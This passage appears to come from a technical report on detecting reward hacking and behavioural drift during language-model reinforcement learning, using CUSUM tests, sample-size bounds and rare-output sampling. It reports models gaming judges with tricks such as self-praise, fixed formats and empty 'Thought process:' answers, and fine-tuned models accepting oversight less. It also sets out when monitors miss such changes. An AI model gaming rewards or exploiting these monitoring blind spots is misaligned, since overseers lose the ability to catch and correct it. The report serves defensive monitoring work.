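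| Feature rewarded | Task | Onset (step) | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing phrases | Health questions | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Fixed three-part format | Following instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
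| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Onset in this sense comes after the exploit has begun. Even at the lowest threshold for the difference, 0.08, 16% of answers already earn the bonus.

After onset, the frequency of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format. When the feature was particular words in health answers, its share among high-scoring answers rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The Hindi slice would supply about three prompts in that time. The three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. It may have spread slowly because the model could produce it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

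### A growing exploit, step by step

An exploit usually raises the training score, so a test for falling scores can't detect it. Suppose instead that an automatic check flags answers that look like a known exploit. Normally 0.1% of answers are look-alikes by accident. From the first step of the run, this share doubles every 20 steps, so after t steps it is

p = 0.001 × 2^(t/20).

With p0 = 0.001, the information from one answer is

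p × ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)).

At step 49 this is about 0.0048 nats per rollout, or 1.2 nats for all 256 rollouts in the step. The total expected evidence is the sum over steps. The threshold is ln(N/0.05), as before, where N is 128,000 if the exploit affects all prompts and 1,280 if it affects only Hindi ones.

| | All prompts affected | Only Hindi prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
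| Relevant rollouts per step | 256 | 2.56 |
| Evidence threshold (nats) | 14.8 | 10.15 |
| Step at which expected evidence crosses it | 49 | 119 |
| Share of look-alikes at that step | 0.5% | 6% |
| Look-alikes expected by then | 34 | 4.6 |
| Look-alikes expected without the exploit | 12.5 | 0.3 |

The slice has a hundredth of the data, but its alarm comes only 70 steps later because the exploit keeps growing. If all prompts are affected, lowering the false alarm probability from 5% to 0.5% would delay the alarm by only about two steps.

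This idealized calculation assumes that the test uses the true growth path and normal rate, that rollouts are independent, and that the evidence equals its expected value. The evidence can differ a lot from that value. In the Hindi case, its standard deviation at step 119 is about 7 nats, so the alarm could easily come 15 steps earlier or later.

Knowing the exact growth path helps less than one might expect. By the same expected-value calculation, an ordinary Bernoulli CUSUM set for a jump from 0.1% to 0.5% would cross its threshold near step 51 if all prompts are affected. A poorly chosen target delays detection more, and a CUSUM set for a jump to 5% would not cross until about step 81. If the growth rate is unknown, averaging the evidence over ten candidate rates, as before, delays detection by at most about two steps for all prompts and four for Hindi. Liang and colleagues instead search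 for the rate that best fits the data.

A contaminated baseline does more harm. If the baseline rate of 0.34% comes from the first 60 steps, testing can't start until step 61, and the evidence crosses the threshold near step 73, when 1.3% of answers are look-alikes.

The crossings depend most on how correlated the answers to the same prompt are. If the 16 answers to a prompt were always all look-alikes or all normal, the crossings would move to step 87 for all prompts and step 172 for Hindi, by which point 39% of Hindi answers would be look-alikes. Early in its growth, an exploit will often appear in only one or two answers to a prompt, so the actual crossings probably fall between these steps and those in the table.

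### Whether an alarm leaves time to act

If the growth continued at the same rate, half of the answers would exploit the flaw by about step 179. An alarm at step 49 leaves 130 steps to respond, and one at step 119 leaves 60. If the Hindi answers are fully correlated, the alarm leaves only seven steps.

The engineer can pause the run, return to an earlier version of the model and repair the judge. But closing one loophole may not be enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model against judges that accept certain empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They repeated two runs with the dominant trick blocked. In each, another trick began to spread instead, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

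Their results also support forecasting exploitation before the run begins. For each trick, they multiply the number of rollouts per step by the starting model's chance of producing the trick and the judge's chance of accepting it. This product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded uses per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure spread first. The step at which it took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure.

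Lyu and colleagues define take-off as a rise of five percentage points in the share of wrong but accepted answers, at two successive evaluations. Before a trick took off, the model had received between 234 and 804 rewards for it, so an engineer who knows which tricks to count has plenty of data in the training log early on.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that the initial rate is a poor guide. Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and also measured how often the judge accepts each trick, whereas Deng and colleagues varied the settings. Exposure has two limits. The untouched model produced the 14 tricks only 19 times in total across 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data. The method also can't forecast a trick that nobody has listed.

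Forecasts can also guide the choice of training set-up. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four prompt orders. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model.

Reading the outputs can reveal an exploit that no forecast listed. The detection agent in the table compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, and then narrowed down when the change began. It saw the prompts, answers, training scores and grading criteria, but not the clean score. It placed the onset inside the reference range in four of the six runs and five or six steps too early in the other two. The agent uses its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like, so this result doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof.

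Simpler monitors did worse. One read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed the exploit in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* also found that two existing monitors did poorly in the early steps of a mathematics run, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed cases and false alarms) of at most 53% and 43%. Its own method, which examines the gradients an answer produces in the model, worked from the earliest checkpoints.

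However, the agent read complete logs, so it could use late answers, where the exploit was obvious, to find where the exploit began. All six runs contained an exploit, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. Reading a run costs only about five cents, so an engineer could repeat the reading every few steps, but each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

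## Which changes a whole run hides, and what extra sampling reveals

Reading a log, like testing its scores, can only use the rollouts that the run happened to produce. We can estimate in advance whether there will be enough of them to detect a particular change. It will probably stay hidden if

effective samples after the change × information per sample < evidence threshold.

If the share of bad Hindi scores rises from 1% to 2%, each score adds 0.0039 nats of evidence on average, so it takes about 2,590 scores to reach the threshold of 10.15 nats. The whole run supplies 1,280, so the expected evidence reaches only about half the threshold, even if the rise is present from the first step and the rollouts are independent.

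The table gives the expected number of steps to an alarm for four rises in the share of bad scores and three slice sizes. In the correlated rows, answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, so the 16 answers count as 2.9 independent ones, and the test treats each prompt as one observation. The run has 500 steps, so a figure above 500 means an alarm is expected only after the run ends.

| Slice and rollouts | 5% to 10% | 1% to 5% | 1% to 2% | 0.1% to 1% |
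|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, independent | 24 | 12 | 124 | 35 |
| 10%, correlated | 101 | 50 | 531 | 148 |
| 1%, independent | 192 | 96 | 1,013 | 282 |
| 1%, correlated | 767 | 384 | 4,050 | 1,130 |
| 0.1%, independent | 1,480 | 742 | 7,830 | 2,180 |
| 0.1%, correlated | 5,280 | 2,640 | 27,900 | 7,750 |

In the 0.1% slice, which gets about eight prompts in the whole run, none of the four rises can be detected. In the Hindi slice with correlated rollouts, only the rise from 1% to 5% can be detected, and only if it begins before about step 116. Every entry implies a similar period at the end of the run when a change would begin too late to be detected. Huang and Veeravalli define latency only for changes that leave enough time for detection, which excludes this period.

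The condition describes expected evidence, so an alarm can come earlier or later by chance. With independent rollouts, the rise from 1% to 2% still has roughly a one-in-seven chance of triggering an alarm during the run. The rise from 1% to 5% takes 96 steps on average to trigger an alarm, but more than 150 in about one run in five.

Lowering the threshold to 4.9 nats, as in the chart described earlier, would detect the rise from 1% to 2% sooner, after about 1,250 scores, but that is almost exactly the whole run.

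### Hidden during the run but visible at the end

If CUSUM misses a change, another test might still find it. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) gives two limits for detecting a shift in the average, based on the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, times the number of samples after the change. Up to constant factors, detection is impossible if this product is below ln(1/α), where α is the permitted false alarm probability, and possible if it is above the logarithm of the number of samples divided by α. Saha and Ramdas prove a similar limit for other kinds of change. As α shrinks, the chance of detecting a change in fewer than ln(1/α)/I samples goes to zero, where I is the information per sample.

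With α at 5% and 1,280 samples, the two logarithms are 3.0 and 10.15. They differ because the change point is unknown, so a single test on all the scores at the end of the run avoids that difference.

For the rise from 1% to 2%, the whole run gives 5.0 nats, between the two figures. Without drift, we expect 12.8 bad scores among the 1,280. An engineer who waits until step 500 and signals if there are 20 or more bad scores has a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 89% chance of detecting a rise that was present from the start. The same rise would probably not have triggered the CUSUM. The engineer can use both tests by giving each half of the 5% false alarm probability. The final test then signals at 21 or more bad scores and still has about 85% power, and the CUSUM threshold rises by only 0.69 nats.

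Even a test at the end of the run can't reliably detect some changes. To reach 80% power with a 5% false alarm probability, any test needs at least 1.9 nats of information in total, even when the exact start of the change is known. With correlated rollouts, the run provides only 0.9 nats on the rise from 1% to 2%, so no test with that false alarm probability can have much more than an even chance of detecting it. In the 0.1% slice with correlated rollouts, the run provides less than 1 nat on each of the four rises.

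### What silence means

If the share of bad answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n answers with no bad ones are compatible with any rate up to about 3/n. Drug regulators use this rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as one age group, which supports using it for slices.

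If the Hindi slice produced no disastrous answers in 1,280 independent rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%. It could be as high as 1.3% if the rollouts are worth only 233 independent ones, and 3.7% if all 16 answers to a prompt always fail together.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, shows how much the choice of unit matters. In a test with no real signal to find, none of 20 components produced a false detection, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately in each operating regime gives none in 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The protocol bases its safety conclusion on the 20 components. (The rule of three would give 15% for 20 samples. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30.)

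A few safe answers to a prompt are very weak evidence that the model will keep answering it safely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers per prompt from each of four models. All three answers were safe in 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, but three safe answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt. A small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures.

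A reported zero is also hard to interpret without its denominator. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. The denominator was repeated attempts at one task for OpenAI, tasks with 30 attempts each for Anthropic, and challenges with 5 to 30 attempts for Google. Without the counts, a "0%" could even be a small number rounded down.

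Kaur compares a clean result with a single bad output as evidence about whether a harm rate is p or half of p. With 520 prompts, the clean result is the stronger evidence only if p is above 0.13%. At low rates, a clean result is very weak evidence. For the Hindi slice, 1,280 independent clean rollouts multiply the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by about 1.9. With 233 effective samples, the factor is only 1.1.

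The absence of an alarm also needs careful interpretation. If the share of bad Hindi scores doubled from 5% to 10% halfway through the run, a CUSUM would miss it about 30% of the time with independent rollouts. The lack of an alarm therefore lowers the odds of that change by a factor of about three. For a rise from 1% to 2% at the start of the run, the factor is at most 1.2, because the CUSUM would probably not have raised an alarm even if the rise had happened.

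### Reporting the largest drift that could remain

A monitoring report is more useful if it replaces "no drift detected" with the largest drift that the data still allow. Suppose Hindi scores averaged 0.69 over the last 250 steps, compared with a known starting level of 0.70. Those steps supply 640 rollouts, worth about 116 independent ones, so the average has a standard error of 0.0185. The 95% upper limit on the drop is

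0.01 + 1.645 × 0.0185 = 0.04.

The engineer can then report an observed drop of 0.01 and rule out drops above 0.04 with 95% confidence. If the rollouts were independent, the limit would be 0.023. If the starting level is an estimate, the calculation has to include its error too.

This limit applies to the average over the whole window. A drop that began 50 steps ago affects only a fifth of the window, so scores could have fallen by 0.20 in those 50 steps without breaking the limit. Anyone who updates the figure throughout the run also needs a confidence sequence, which is wider.

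### Kaplan's measurements of drift

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change a set of test questions can detect. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of training answers that were subtly harmful ranged from 0% to 100%. The models then answered questions on other subjects, and a third model classified each reply as aligned or not.

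One set of questions tests for self-interest by checking whether a model declines resources or influence its task doesn't require. It has 30 basic questions, called stems, each in six wordings. A second set of the same size tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A third has 35 harmful requests, each in one wording.

Kaplan used a paired design, comparing one version's answers with another's for the same wording. Because the six wordings of a stem tend to get similar answers, the error estimates treat the stem as the independent unit. Treating the wordings as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of up to three.

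Every version also answered all the questions twice. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. On self-interest, the differences in this null test averaged 0.6 percentage points across 40 versions and settings, though individual differences were typically about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

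The table gives the smallest shifts, in percentage points, that the study could detect with 80% power. The ranges cover two comparisons for each model and setting.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

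Small shifts are easiest to detect when a model nearly always answers the same way. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 63% for Llama. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many stems.

Most of the noise came from random variation in the models' answers. The scorer contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, and when it rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Adding more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better scorer.

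A preliminary run shows that an overall score can miss concentrated drift. It compared the original Qwen with a version trained only on harmful advice, using 47 stems on seven aspects of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. Kaplan wrote new stems for both aspects before the main study, because picking the aspects with the largest shifts tends to exaggerate the size of those shifts. On the new self-interest stems, the drop was about 12 points relative to a version trained on correct advice.

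When Kaplan found no drift, the study reported how much drift could have gone undetected. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the version trained on correct advice, with a bound of 2.9 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same version scored 30 points lower, so the bound was valid only with reasoning on.

These figures come from fine-tuning, so they show what a set of questions can detect, not how much drift reinforcement learning causes. They also depend on keeping everything else fixed, because readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest detectable shift. The study would be far too small for rare behaviours. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

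### Drawing more prompts from the slice

An engineer can also sample a rare slice more often. If Hindi prompts made up 10% of each batch instead of 1%, detecting a rise from 1% to 5% with correlated rollouts would take 50 steps instead of 384. The total number of rollouts would stay the same, but other prompts would get about 9% fewer.

Sampling Hindi more often also changes what the model learns. Ten times as much training on Hindi may prevent a decline that the original mix would have caused. Weighting each Hindi rollout by 0.1 and every other rollout by 1.1 in the update restores the intended balance on average. Computing the overall average score requires the same weights.

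Alternatively, the engineer can generate the extra Hindi rollouts for monitoring and leave them out of the updates. That adds about 23 rollouts per step, or 9%. Generating and grading rollouts took 56.5% of the compute in Xiaomi's larger run, so with a similar split the extra rollouts would add about 5% to total compute.

Using more prompts with fewer answers each gives more evidence from the same number of rollouts. The table shows this for the Hindi slice, again with a correlation of 0.3 and a rise from 1% to 5%.

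| Answers per prompt | Hindi prompts in the run | Effective samples | Steps to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 233 | 384 |
| 8 | 160 | 413 | 237 |
| 4 | 320 | 674 | 158 |

The disadvantage is that GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, and the average of four scores is a noisier standard than the average of 16. With a single answer per prompt, GRPO has nothing to compare it with. Rollouts generated only for monitoring don't need this comparison, so they can all come from different prompts.

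### A probe budget for the rise from 1% to 2%

Another option is to pause training at regular checkpoints and have the current model answer a set of probe prompts. All the answers then come from the same version of the model, so normal answers from before a change can't dilute the evidence. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, a lasting change will affect an entire set of answers within 50 steps of its start.

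Suppose the engineer wants to detect a rise from 1% to 2% this way. The run has ten checkpoints, so each test can have a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. If the normal rate is known and the answers are independent, 80% power takes about 1,600 answers per checkpoint, with an alarm at 28 bad ones. Over the run, this adds 16,000 rollouts, or 12.5% of what the run already generates. The ordinary Hindi rollouts supply only 128 answers in 50 steps.

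The table compares this with other ways of detecting the same rise within 50 steps. The first row gives the number at which the expected evidence reaches the CUSUM threshold, so its chance of detecting the rise is only about 50%. The other rows have 80% power.

| Sampling plan | Extra rollouts in the run | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| About 69 answers every step, each to a new prompt | 34,000 | 27% |
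| 1,600 prompts at each checkpoint, one answer each | 16,000 | 12.5% |
| 100 fixed prompts at each checkpoint, 16 answers each | 16,000 | 12.5% |
| 550 new prompts at each checkpoint, 16 answers each | 88,000 | 69% |

Sampling at every step costs more partly because the CUSUM threshold rises to 13.4 nats with 34,000 scores.

The 100 fixed prompts are as efficient as 1,600 single answers if the engineer compares the current model's answers to each prompt with the starting model's, as described under pooling. But the result applies only to those 100 prompts, so damage on other kinds of Hindi prompt can go unnoticed. Using 1,600 fixed prompts with one answer each requires the same number of answers and covers more of the slice, if the engineer can find that many prompts.

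The normal rate has to be measured on the starting model, and estimating it to within about 0.15 percentage points takes another 16,000 answers. The probes must also stay out of the training data, or the model may improve on them while it gets worse on the rest of the slice. Even then, a model that recognises test questions may answer them differently. Both judge models rated Kaplan's questions as test-like, although the most test-like ones drifted no less than the others.

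### Sampling that seeks out rare outputs

Probing takes many more samples when the bad outputs are much rarer than 1%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by sampling from a copy of the model whose internal activations they adjust to make harmful outputs more common. They then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy.

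For example, suppose 100 of 500 outputs from the altered copy are harmful, and the original model is 1% as likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful outputs is then 100 × 0.01/500, or 0.2%. We would expect only one harmful output in 500 samples from the original model.

In tests on harmful requests and on two kinds of misaligned behaviour, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It estimated rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The accuracy comparison on harmful requests excluded requests that produced no harmful output in 10,000 direct samples, so it does not test the method on the rarest cases.

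Direct sampling also revealed harmful replies that checking one answer per request would miss. Llama 3.1 8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights, which a developer has during training. The engineer would probably also have to adjust the altered copy as training changes the model. A bigger problem for monitoring a slice is that the method estimates the rate for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model, and the rate often varied by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Covering a slice therefore still takes many prompts, and the saving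 of 10 to 20 times doesn't apply directly to the probe budget above.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's replies. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most severe replies. It varies these at random, keeping only variants whose replies meet a severity cut-off, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It then raises the cut-off and repeats. Each completed stage reduces the estimated probability by a factor of ten.

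In one test, the bad outcome was a reply of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cut-off rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243, and about 23% of the final set reached 6,000. The estimated probability of such a reply is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The test took 3,700 replies. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one reply that long on average.

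In the main tests, the method used 200 to 3,700 replies to estimate probabilities as low as about 1 in 4,000. Eshra and colleagues give no overall figure for the saving. In all four cases where they compared it with direct sampling, the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling.

The prompts in these tests are artificial. The method converts random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model, so the probabilities don't describe what real users would see. Replacing the small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the same small model when comparing models, which would also allow comparisons between checkpoints. Sampling 3,700 replies from each of ten checkpoints would add 29% to the rollouts in the running example.

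The staged search also needs milder cases from which to find the worst ones. It works well for very long replies because the search can start from a prompt that produces 2,000 tokens to find one that produces 6,000. The habit described earlier has no milder cases, because it gives one Hindi answer in 500 a score of zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

A search for failures can detect drift only if it succeeds more often on a damaged model than on a healthy one. Kaur gives an example of a search that finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed search is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts would be for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. If the search instead finds harm in 85% of safe models, even five failed searches together provide less evidence than one did in the first case. It is therefore worth running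 the search on the starting model first, because a search that already succeeds there almost every time can detect little further decline.
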